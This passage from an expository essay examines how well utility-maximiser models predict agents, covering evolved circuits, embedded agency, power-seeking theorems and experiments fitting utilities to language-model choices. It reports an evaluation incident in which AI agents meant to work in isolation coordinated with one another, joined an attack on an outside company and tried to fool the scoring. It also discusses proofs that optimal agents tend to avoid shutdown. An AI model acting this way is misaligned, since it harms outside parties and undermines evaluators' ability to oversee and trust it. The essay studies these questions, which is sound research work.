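So far the modeller has known the utility function. With people, an observer usually has to infer both what they want and how they go wrong from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann, whose argument about short descriptions came up earlier, conclude that behaviour can't separate the two without further assumptions. Their reasoning has three steps:

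1. Behaviour comes from a reward function and a planner together. The planner includes all of a person's reasoning, biases and limits.
2. For any reward function, some planner turns it into the observed behaviour. In the extreme case, the planner ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour regardless. So behaviour alone rules out no reward function.
3. Preferring short descriptions doesn't pick out the intended pair, for the reasons given earlier.

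One of those reasons, that the intended pair is longer than the trivial ones, is only a conjecture. But even if the conjecture were false, simplicity would fail because it doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

Suppose a café customer always orders tea, or coffee if there is no tea, and drinks water only if there is nothing else. The customer could be a good planner, who picks the drink with the highest reward, with rewards of 2 for tea, 1 for coffee and 0 for water. The customer could also be a perverse planner, who picks the drink with the lowest reward, with rewards of −2, −1 and 0. When the tea runs out, the perverse planner compares −1 with 0 and also picks coffee. Both explanations give the same prediction for every menu, so a waiter who wants to predict the next order can use either. But a waiter who wants to treat the customer to a favourite drink should bring tea if the customer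 is a good planner and water if the customer is a perverse one.

Amin and Singh's experimenter could learn more about a system's rewards by watching it in new environments, but only by assuming that it behaved optimally. Without that assumption, watching the café customer choose from more menus won't show which of the two explanations is right. The noisy-choice formula has the same problem if β can be negative, because reversing the signs of both β and the rewards leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

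The ambiguity matters to anyone trying to help. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier proof that if no reward function can be ruled out, then whatever a helper does, there is some reward function under which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

An assumption can restore identification. If the waiter assumes that β is positive, he or she can rule out the perverse planner. If the waiter also fixes the value of β, the frequencies of noisy choices determine the differences in utility. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and that these judgments often agree. They infer that people must share assumptions not learned from observation alone, which they call *normative assumptions*. Anyone who estimates preferences and errors together, whether for shoppers or for language models, needs such an assumption.

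People's mistakes are often systematic, so the assumption that they are random noise can easily be wrong. A model that makes this assumption will interpret a repeated mistake as a preference. For example, it will infer that someone who always forgets their umbrella likes getting wet. Some researchers have therefore built specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, into the planner and estimated them together with the preferences. Another approach, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try, starts with a noisily rational planner and lets it adapt to the data.

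They are less hopeful about treating human biases as the best use of limited computation in the environments where people evolved. This would connect the planner to the models of limited computation above, but they think it would be extremely difficult in practice, and it assumes that people's goals are roughly what evolution selected for. Penalising slow planners doesn't help either, because a planner that ignores the reward function takes hardly any longer to run than the policy it produces.

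Looking inside the system may help more. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if he holds one unlikely pair of cards. He has been betting very confidently. She calls, so she stays in and the better hand wins. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, an observer could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the observer would have to be sure that a variable called "cards" represents the cards, which is much harder to establish in a human brain.

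### Testing a model of the limits

Whether behaviour comes from wants or mistakes matters most for prediction when the limits change. Suppose someone buys chocolate on the way home every evening. They may want it, or they may be trying to give it up and failing when they see it. Both explanations predict that they will buy it tomorrow. If the shop starts requiring orders a day in advance, a person who wants chocolate will probably order it, while one who buys it on impulse probably won't.

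A model with limits has more parameters than one without, so it will nearly always fit the recorded choices better. The extra parameters are justified only if they also improve predictions of choices that the modeller didn't use to fit them. Suppose the commuter with the 90% habit and β = 1 faces a two-unit difference every morning, favouring the left-hand road on half the mornings and the right-hand road on the rest. With enough data, a modeller who leaves out the habit will estimate β at about 0.47, and so conclude that the commuter cares less than half as much about the difference as they really do. On new mornings, that model will score about −0.59 nats each on average, compared with −0.38 for a model that includes the habit and −0.69 for a uniform guess. Over 100 new mornings, including the habit improves the total score by about 21 nats. If the commuter had no habit, the extra parameter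 would fit chance patterns in the old mornings and usually make the new predictions slightly worse.

The new choices should also vary the limit that the model describes. If a modeller claims that β is proportional to thinking time, they can fit β to choices made in one second and then predict choices made in two. Accurate predictions would be evidence that the model has captured a limit on computation and not just a stable taste. However, a model that combines a perverse planner with the opposite reward function would score the same on this test.

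## When the available actions cannot be listed in advance

A farmer fences off a vegetable patch and leaves a goat in the field outside. The farmer knows that the goat prefers vegetables to grass, but predicts that it will eat grass because it can't get through the fence. The goat climbs onto a parked trailer, jumps the fence and eats the cabbages.

The farmer had the right utility function but the wrong action set. The forecast compared only the actions the farmer had thought of, so knowing the goat's tastes more precisely would not have helped. The trailer had been there all along, so the environment had not changed as it did when the warehouse manager moved the charger.

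Adding an action to a set can't lower the highest expected utility available in it. A maximiser with more actions than the modeller listed will therefore expect to do at least as well as the model predicts, and sometimes much better. The model is also more likely to mispredict a system that is better at finding its best action, since a less capable system might never notice an action the modeller left out.

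A modeller can reserve some probability for actions that aren't on the list. Reserving 5% lowers the log score by about 0.05 nats per choice when the list is complete, and prevents a score of minus infinity if the system takes an unlisted action. But even with this precaution, the farmer wouldn't have known to move the trailer.

### A circuit that worked as a radio

An oscillator is a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady frequency. Engineers usually build one around a capacitor, which sets the timing. The engineer Paul Layzell wanted a computer to find a design without capacitors. He plugged ten transistors into a board of electronic switches, and an evolutionary algorithm tried out many switch settings, kept those that scored best and combined them to make new ones. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, give the score as

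a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|).

Here a is the strength of the circuit's output, f is its average frequency over 20 samples, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies in those samples, and k is a constant. The target was 25,000 cycles per second. A circuit therefore scored higher if its output was strong and its frequency was steady and close to the target. Layzell rewarded strength even when the output was noise, because transistors rarely start oscillating by chance and the search needed something to improve at the beginning.

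Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. They were apparently amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and these signals stayed steady enough during the two milliseconds of sampling to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

Someone who assumed that the search was selecting for a stable oscillator had the goal slightly wrong. But someone who knew the exact scoring formula would probably have made the same forecast, because generating a signal seemed to be the only way to score well, and they would not have considered that the system could receive one instead.

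In another sense the list was complete, because the algorithm could only choose switch settings and Layzell could in principle have written down every one. But nobody had written down what each setting would do in that particular room. The forecast fails whether we call radio reception a missing action or an unforeseen consequence of a listed action.

Other circuits used their surroundings in stranger ways. In earlier experiments, some relied on the oscilloscope that Layzell used to measure them for a path to ground, and stopped working when he unplugged it. Some of the successful oscillators ran until someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Swapping a circuit's transistors for nominally identical ones could change its frequency by up to 30%.

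A simulation would not have revealed these possibilities in advance. Layzell built one that included all the stray capacitance he expected in the real circuits, and the simulated circuits failed to oscillate. Once he knew about the oscilloscope, he added it to a simulation as a simple resistance, and that circuit worked. Bird and Layzell argue that this limitation is general, because whoever writes a simulation has to decide beforehand which parts of the world can affect the system. Taylor (2003) similarly argues in *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems* that simulated organisms can't evolve ways of interacting with their environment beyond those the designer has provided. A system that behaves as predicted in a simulation therefore gives little evidence that the modeller's action set is complete.

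Engineers can avoid such surprises by restricting the components, for example by making each one act as an on-off switch. This makes the circuits easier to understand, but the search can no longer find the more unusual designs that motivated the experiment.

### Systems that are part of their environment

The standard model assumes that a system and its environment affect each other only through fixed channels for observations and actions. Layzell's circuits violated this assumption, because the board's tracks, the power supply and the measuring instrument all turned out to be inputs.

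Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that the assumption that available actions can be listed in advance fails for every physical agent. They compare Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to influence. Alexei sees the game only through a screen and affects it only through a controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and nothing in it can change how he thinks. Emmy has no fixed inputs and outputs, and she is too small to hold a complete model of the world. She can alter herself, and because she is made of the same materials as her surroundings, they can alter her too.

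Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". AIXI, the theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, is one example. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. This criticism appears earlier in Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which credits it to Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring and adds that an agent that accounts for its own vulnerability will choose actions to protect itself. A modeller who lists only the actions that directly advance the agent's task will miss these protective actions.

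If a system can alter itself, even a correct list of its actions can go out of date. Suppose a cleaning robot's arm can reach the device that limits its speed. The modeller correctly lists everything the robot can do today, including pulling the device off. If the robot does that, tomorrow it will be able to move in ways that were impossible when the modeller made the list.

It can also be unclear how much of the world an action controls. Suppose two robots run the same program, and each can either take $1 for itself or have $3 sent to the other. If a robot treats its choice as affecting only itself, it takes the dollar, because it is then $1 better off whatever the other robot does. If it treats the program's choice as determining what both robots do, it has the $3 sent and expects to receive $3 itself. The prediction therefore depends on what the robot takes its choice to affect, as in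 Newcomb's problem.

In Demski and Garrabrant's most surprising example, an agent has only two actions available, taking a $5 note or taking a $10 note. The agent is a program that can reason about its own code, and its goal is to get as much money as possible. It spends a long time searching for a proof that taking the $5 would pay more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

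Given enough time, the agent takes the $5. If it proved the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing", it would take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an if-statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and the agent can prove this. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, an agent that can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true can also prove the statement itself. The agent eventually finds that proof.

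A utility-maximiser model with the right utility function and a complete list of actions would have predicted that the system would take the $10. The example is artificial, since few real systems choose by looking for proofs about themselves, and Demski and Garrabrant admit that it depends partly on the $10 being the default. But it shows a real gap in the expected utility formula, which needs the probability of each outcome given each action. If a system is already certain that it won't take an action, the usual calculation of that probability divides zero by zero.

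These difficulties are worse for the agent than for someone watching it. An observer who has the program's code can work out that it takes the $5. But to use a utility-maximiser model, the observer still has to specify what belongs to the system and what the system can do. Researchers are looking for a formal model without this boundary between the system and its environment. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), for example, treats the environment as a computation that also runs the agent.

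### Agents outside their assumed confines

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an evaluation of AI agents' hacking skills in which the agents were meant to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report from the evaluation group METR, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another anyway, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. The agents seemed to care mainly about understanding how the scoring worked, and less about stealing the answers.

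Predictions based on the assumed action set failed because it covered only what each agent could do alone inside its own test. The most natural assumption about the agents' goal, that each wanted to solve its task as set, also failed, because it would not have predicted the attempts to fool the scoring system. Assuming that the agents wanted the answers would not have been enough either, since Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers. Even the assumption that each agent wanted a high score for itself fits imperfectly, because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

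The two errors are connected because the extra actions made a difference in goals visible. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. If the agents really had been confined, one whose goal was to solve an impossible task and one whose goal was only to pass would both have failed, and an observer might have seen little difference between them.

### Predicting the result without the steps

A forecaster who can't list a system's actions may still be able to predict the result. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives the example of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a weaker grandmaster. An ordinary player can't predict Kasparov's moves, and would guess the same move for either player in any given position. But the player can predict that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won.

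A forecast that Kasparov will probably win contains much less information than a prediction of all his moves, but it is the information that matters to someone betting on the game. If Kasparov has about 30 legal moves each time and makes 40 of them, predicting every one would gain 40 × log 30, or about 136 nats, over a uniform guess. Giving him a 90% chance of winning gains about one nat if he wins, compared with assigning equal chances to a win, a draw and a loss.

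Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict where the car will end up even though he can't predict any of the turns. To do this, he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough, and knows the city well enough.

Each of these conditions can fail. If Kasparov is playing a child and wants the child to enjoy the game, he may lose on purpose. If he is playing someone equally strong, we can't predict the winner from knowing that both want to win. The observer also needs evidence of a player's strength, which usually comes from earlier results against similar opponents. And the result has to be possible. Nobody can win at noughts and crosses against an opponent who makes no mistakes, and even Kasparov can't win when his king is his only remaining piece.

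A correct forecast of the result can also omit what the forecaster most needs to know. In Layzell's experiment, it was correct to predict that the search would find circuits with high scores, but Layzell could not have predicted the radios from that. Anyone affected by a system's side effects needs to know something about how it gets its results.

A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, objects that a predictable result with unpredictable steps is not unusual. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but over many tosses close to half will be heads, even though the coin has no goal. This is a fair objection to using unpredictable steps as a sign of intelligence.

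If the first 20 of 100 coin tosses all come up heads, we should expect about 60 heads in total, because the later tosses don't compensate for the earlier ones. But if the driver takes a wrong turn, the later turns usually do compensate, so the passenger can still expect to reach the airport.

### Small targets and wide basins

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* uses this kind of recovery to define an *optimising system*. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, the *basin of attraction*, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both the thing doing the optimising and the thing it acts on, so the definition doesn't require a boundary between agent and environment or a list of the agent's actions.

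One of Flint's examples is a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a plan for a house. If someone knocks down a wall at night, the builders rebuild it the next day. We can predict that the house will get built without knowing who will lay which brick. By contrast, if someone nudges a satellite, it doesn't tend to return to its old orbit. A rock that stays wherever anyone puts it doesn't meet Flint's definition either, because it has as many possible final positions as starting positions. The bare claim "it maximises some utility function" can't exclude the rock.

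Another example is a short program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly replaces it with

x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2).

When the guess is 1, the next guess is 1.004, and the guesses rise slowly towards 1.414. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, the next guess is 2.916, and the guesses fall slowly towards the same value.

The program's result depends on the first guess, although Flint writes that any number will do. From −1 the program goes to −1.414, from 0 it doesn't move, and from 100 it jumps to about −3,900 and then moves further and further away. As Flint says elsewhere in the essay, every basin has an edge, and a forecaster who has only seen small disturbances may not know where that edge is.

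Flint also compares optimising systems by how robust they are and how easily they can be *retargeted*. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley from any point on the slopes, but a barrier will stop it. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. The robot is also easy to retarget, since a tiny change to its memory could make it take the ball somewhere else, whereas no tiny change would redirect a ball rolling freely. Robustness helps with prediction, but retargetability limits how long a prediction stays good, because a small change to the robot's memory may make a forecast based on its old target useless.

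Four researchers later tried to connect Flint's definition to expected utility. They treat each possible history of the whole system as a path through its configurations and give every path a probability and a utility. The value of an event is then the average value of the different ways it could happen:

value(p) = Σ P(pᵢ given p) × value(pᵢ), summed over the ways pᵢ in which p could happen.

Each action makes one event true, and a maximiser picks the action with the highest value. The researchers hoped to prove that the whole system becomes a more robust optimiser as the maximiser gets more actions to choose from. They set out the framework but left the theorem for later work.

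The theorem would need some restrictions. Suppose a robot is trying to get a ball as low as possible and can only push it along the ground. The ball then ends up at the bottom of the valley from almost any starting point. If the robot also learns to lift the cover off a deep well, the ball will end up in the well. The new action helps the robot but makes the original forecast wrong. Predicting results therefore still requires some knowledge of the available actions, because they help determine the best result the robot can reach.

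The same researchers also questioned the requirement that the target be small, because "small" depends on how we measure the possibilities. Suppose a machine can make cubes with edges of up to 10 cm but always makes them with edges under 5 cm. The target covers half the possible edge lengths but only an eighth of the possible volumes. A good optimiser makes its target likely, so the target isn't small if we measure by probability, though that may seem a more natural measure. We could instead ask how likely the target would be without the optimiser. That works for a building site, where we can imagine removing the builders, but it isn't obvious what to remove when the system is a ball in a valley.

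In practice, a forecaster can choose a baseline, such as builders who move bricks at random, and state how unlikely the target would be under it. This is like choosing a uniform guess as the baseline when measuring how much a utility function improves prediction. The choice makes the forecast usable, but it doesn't give a definition everyone must accept. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* still treats finding an exact definition as a core research problem.

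### When the goal is unknown too

Yudkowsky's method requires knowing the goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what we can predict without knowing it, and proves that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, and in particular to avoid being switched off.

In a simplified version of their main example, a robot at a junction can switch itself off, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and can never return to the junction. It can stay permanently in any of four states: switched off, at the one resting place in the left room, or at either of the two in the right room. It maximises only its long-run average reward, so it goes to whichever of these states has the highest reward.

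Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Switching off has the highest reward in 6 of them, the left room in 6 and the right room in 12. So the robot should stay on in three quarters of cases, even though we don't know which reward belongs to which state.

"Most" in the theorems refers to a count of reward functions. For every reward function, Turner and colleagues consider all the ways of reassigning its rewards to different states, and count how many of them favour each action. At least as many favour the action that keeps more options open as favour the alternative. Each reassignment counts equally, whether or not anyone would build a system with that reward function.

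The proof relies on a symmetry in the environment. The larger option has to contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that if we swap the labels of some states, everything the robot could do after taking the smaller option becomes something it could do after taking the larger one. In the example, we can swap the left room's resting place with one of the right room's. This swap turns any reward function that favours going left into one that favours going right. Each reward function that favours going left is therefore matched with one that favours going right, and some that favour going right remain unmatched.

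If the robot values sooner rewards more than later ones, the copy has to match whole futures, step by step, which few environments allow. If the robot cares only about its long-run average reward, only the states it can keep visiting have to match, so the theorems apply much more widely. In Pac-Man, for instance, dying leads to a single "game over" state while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities, so most reward functions favour staying alive. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, raised the proven share of reassignments that favour staying on in the full version of the junction example from at least half to at least three quarters. It also showed that the tendency doesn't require perfect optimisation, because a similar argument works for any decision-maker that is easy enough to retarget.

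The original theorems assume a finite number of states, rewards that depend on states, an optimal policy, and a robot that always knows which state it is in. If utility can instead depend on the complete history of actions and observations, the tendency can disappear. For example, in a deterministic environment where the robot's choices still count as part of the history after it is switched off, every first action begins the same number of histories, so shuffling the utilities among histories favours no first action.

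An action that leads to more options can also be the worse choice for most goals. Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power at a state by the average value it could achieve from there, over many possible goals. With rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1, a robot that can only stay switched off has a power of 1/2, while one that can choose between two resting places has a power of 2/3. In another small environment, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because the state with more options is a detour for most goals.

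### How likely each goal is

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects to the counting itself. He imagines replacing the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the robot can never leave. If Dreamland has nine resting places and the two rooms still have three between them, Dreamland contains the highest reward in 9 of every 12 cases. The theorems then imply that entering Dreamland is usually optimal, although it may be little different from being switched off.

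One reply is that a sensible agent would see all the states in Dreamland as much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but points out that it gives up the counting argument, since the agent's values then no longer depend on how many states there are. Flint's small target has a similar problem, because the size of a set of possibilities depends on how the modeller describes them, and nothing in the environment determines whether "switched off" is one state or nine.

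Thorstad also objects that goals don't arise at random. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could instead have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. Most ways of reassigning values among these four outcomes rank a crime highest, but this is almost no evidence of how likely the person was to grow up wanting to commit one. Training likewise doesn't assign rewards to states at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some reassignments may be more likely than others. They add that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

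The objection seems right about what the theorems prove. Thorstad also argues that a highly capable agent with reasonable, if imperfect, training would reliably learn that disempowering humanity is worse than being switched off. That claim needs evidence about training, and the July 2026 agents are a reason for some caution. Their training had not kept them to the tasks they were given, although they were not trying to disempower anyone.

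Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar try to extend the theory to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They accept that the earlier theorems don't immediately apply to such agents, which may not learn to pursue the reward used in training. They instead assume that the agent has learned one of the goals consistent with that reward. They prove that such an agent is likely to avoid shutting down when it has the choice in a new situation.

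This is closer to the forecast a developer needs, because it excludes goals that training would have corrected. But many goals remain, and the result still depends on how likely training is to produce each of them. If developers also train the agent to accept being switched off in a wide range of situations, goals that favour shutdown may become much more common than their share of the count. To find out how common, researchers have to train such agents and then offer them the choice in situations their training didn't include.

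## How well utility models predict language models

Language models are convenient systems to test, because a researcher can offer one the same choice thousands of times and start each conversation afresh. In the simplest experiments the researcher writes out a menu of two options and the model names one. The action set is then complete, so nothing like the goat's trailer can spoil the forecast. Most of the evidence that utility functions fit language models comes from menus like these. There is much less from open-ended work, where a model can write almost anything. (To say that a model "prefers" something means here only that it tends to choose it.)

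### Fitting utilities to pairwise choices

Suppose a model picks writing a poem over fixing a spreadsheet in 80% of trials, and fixing the spreadsheet over sorting a list in 70%. A *Bradley-Terry* fit gives each option i a utility uᵢ and predicts

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ))).

This is the noisy-choice rule for two options, with β absorbed into the utilities. From the first result, the poem's utility is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 units above the spreadsheet's, and from the second, the spreadsheet's is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 units above the list's. The poem is therefore 2.23 units above the list, so the model should pick the poem over the list about 90% of the time. Offering the model a choice between the poem and the list tests the fit.

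A *Thurstonian* fit assumes that each option's appeal varies across trials in a bell curve, and that the model picks whichever option appeals more on that trial. If every option's appeal varies equally, the fit predicts that the model will pick the poem over the list 91% of the time, so the two methods give nearly the same forecast here.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They found that more capable models made more coherent and more decisive choices.

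Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the exercise with seven models. Their outcomes were political policies and rescues, such as saving 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people of a given religion. They set aside 5% of the pairs in each of four topics and fitted one number per outcome, its utility, to choices from the remaining pairs. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices in the pairs set aside, compared with 50% expected by chance. The 150 outcomes about countries alone form 11,175 pairs, so a fairly short list of numbers summarises many choices.

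Some of these predictions were easy because the rescues differed in how many lives they saved, and the fitted utilities almost always rose with that number. The policies had no such numbers, but the utilities still predicted 92.1% of the choices between them.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Picking the kayak has no consequences for a model, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model chose between two questions and answered the one it picked. In another, it chose between two pieces of professional work, such as a task for an estate agent or an engineer, and began the one it picked. The researchers cut it off after 300 tokens (word-pieces), but the model had no information that they would. In a third, it chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job.

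The models shared several preferences. They chose the short version of a job more often when it was tedious, such as alphabetising words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Their favourite questions were nearly always ones that Wang and colleagues had designed to elicit the kind of essay that models write when told to write anything they like. The median rank correlation between two models' preferences was 0.79 for types of question but only 0.53 for sectors of professional work. An observer who has tested a few models can therefore make a reasonable guess about which types of question the next one will prefer.

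Wang and colleagues measured coherence by counting cycles, in which a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are cycles. Cycles became rarer as the models' scores on an index of general capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. More capable models also had stronger preferences.

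However, the order of the options strongly influenced many models. Listing a piece of work first multiplied its odds of being chosen by 257 for Llama 3.3 70B and divided them by about 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that reasoned before answering tended to have smaller biases.

Position bias complicates the result about cycles. A model that always picks the first option will produce a cycle in a quarter of triples if the researcher shuffles the order of the options, so cycles could become rarer just because position bias shrinks. When Wang and colleagues dropped the most biased models, the correlation for questions weakened a little, to −0.60. For professional work it was −0.25 across the 13 remaining models, too weak to distinguish from no relationship. Wang and colleagues consider the results for all 20 models more representative, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it.

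The argument about coherence is fair, but a forecaster should treat the two causes of cycles differently. Anyone who knows the order of the options can predict a model that always picks the first, but the model's utilities for the tasks don't help. It is like the mouse that always goes right and gets the cheese half the time.

According to Wang and colleagues, Yamin and colleagues (2026) also measured revealed preferences, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, and found that models had only moderate internal coherence. The difference from the 94.4% may be partly due to the choices on offer, since a choice between a thousand lives and one is easier to predict than a choice between two similar tasks.

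### Identical options and irrelevant ones

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*. At the usual setting, the probability of each token is proportional to the exponential of its score. When the model must answer with a single letter, A or B, the scores therefore have the same role as utilities in the noisy-choice rule. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used this to measure attitudes to risk in 12 models, none of which reasoned before answering. They read the scores directly from the seven models with downloadable weights. For the other five, they estimated preferences from repeated choices.

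Each menu offered two investment portfolios, described by their expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent. Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility function

V = μ − r × (μ² + σ²),

where r measures aversion to risk. All 12 models were risk-averse, but r varied nearly fourfold between them. Take a portfolio with a return of 6 and a standard deviation of 10, and another with a return of 12 and a standard deviation of 35. For Qwen 3 8B, with r = 0.0031, the utilities are 5.6 and 7.8, so it should pick the riskier portfolio. For Ministral 3 8B, with r = 0.0114, they are 4.4 and −3.6, so it should pick the safer one. For the seven models with downloadable weights, this one formula accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in the gaps between scores.

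Buchanan and Foster also tested whether the choices met the conditions for a stable utility function. Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and preferences shifted smoothly as the figures changed. Cycles were rare, and 11 of the 12 models ranked at least 95% of the relevant triples consistently. But Buchanan and Foster ran these tests on choices averaged across both orders of presentation, which removes any constant advantage of being listed first.

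Two other tests went badly. In one, both options were the same portfolio, so a model should have been equally likely to say A or B. On an index where 1 means an even split, Qwen 3 14B scored 0.001, or odds of about 2,000 to 1 in favour of one letter. This bias makes no difference when the portfolios are identical, but it can also decide a choice between two portfolios of nearly equal value.

In the other test, Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both originals on both measures. This should have left the odds between the original two unchanged. For Gemma 4 31B, the index corresponds to about a 15-fold change in those odds. The noisy-choice rule still holds within each menu, but the scores can change when the menu does.

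The fitted utilities therefore predict well which of two clearly different portfolios a model will choose. They are much less reliable for close choices, or for how often a model will choose each option, unless the forecaster also knows how the menu will be laid out.

### From menus to open work

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the utilities that predicted 94.4% of choices on menus would also predict how well a model works. They gave the same seven models four writing tasks: essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and Chinese-to-English translations. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The promised outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three other language models compared the two entries without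 seeing what the sponsor had promised.

If the preferred outcomes motivated the models, the entries written for those outcomes should have won clearly more than half the time. The table shows the results for this comparison and four others, leaving out ties.

| Version tested | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize the model ranks high | Prize the model ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6 |
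| Prize the model ranks high | Funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4 |
| Plain request for the best effort | No such request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8 |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, and so on) | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7 |
| Prize that funds something harmful | No prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3 |

The high-ranked prize had no reliable advantage over the low-ranked one in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The panel also called more than half of the 8,400 comparisons a tie, so even the 51.2% applies only to those in which it saw a difference.

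Asking the models for effort had a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations, which shows that they could do better work and that the judges could recognise it. It also made the reports on technical failures 66 words longer on average, while offering a preferred prize added fewer than two words. The prizes still did not matter when the models could reason before writing their essays.

Bigger differences in utility didn't clearly make the preferred prize win more often, either. It won 57.3% of the time in the tenth of comparisons where the two prizes were furthest apart in utility, and 49.6% in the tenth where they were closest. In between, the win rate went up and down without a reliable trend.

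Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier work by Slama and colleagues (2026) with similar results. A model's preferences predicted which donations it recommended and which requests it refused, but had mixed or no effect on how well it performed tasks.

### Why the prize might not matter

A utility maximiser wouldn't always work harder for a better prize. Suppose careful writing costs a model c units of utility and raises its chance of winning by d, and the model believes with probability q that the sponsor will pay. It should write carefully if

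q × d × (U(prize) − U(no prize)) > c.

If a model has no reason to avoid the effort of careful writing, a utility maximiser would work equally hard for a high-ranked prize and a low-ranked one, as long as it preferred both to no prize. That doesn't seem to explain the result, because a model already doing its best would not have improved so much when asked to try harder. The models might also have ranked a few of the low-ranked policies, such as a nationwide ban on abortion, below no prize, in which case a maximiser should have tried to lose. We can't tell from the fitted utilities, because they have no natural zero point.

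That leaves two main explanations. The preferences may not motivate the models at all. Zhou and Ackerman favour this explanation and conclude that a coherent ranking is not evidence of something like a desire. Alternatively, the models may not have believed the promise, since the only evidence for the sponsor was a sentence in the prompt. If q is zero, the prize makes no difference, however highly the model ranks it.

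The result for harmful prizes is evidence that the models did not completely disbelieve the sponsor, since a model that ignored the sponsor should have written equally well whatever the prize would fund. But a harmful phrase in the prompt might lower the quality of the writing even if the model didn't believe the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and some models refused outright. They excluded the refusals from the comparison, but a milder reluctance could still have affected the remaining entries.

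None of these comparisons measured belief directly. A researcher could do that by asking each model how likely the sponsor is to pay, or by showing it that earlier winners were paid. Both readings predict the same behaviour in this competition, but different behaviour from a model that has good reason to think its work will have real effects.

The prizes were also a side effect of winning, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model does worse work on a task it would rather avoid. To find out, a researcher could offer a model pairs of coding tasks, some described as safety research and others as research into making AI more capable. The researcher could then fit utilities to the model's choices and see whether those utilities predict how much of each task it completes when it has no choice. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models, and they warned that goal-like behaviour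 might still appear in later models or in other settings.

### One belief and sixteen answers

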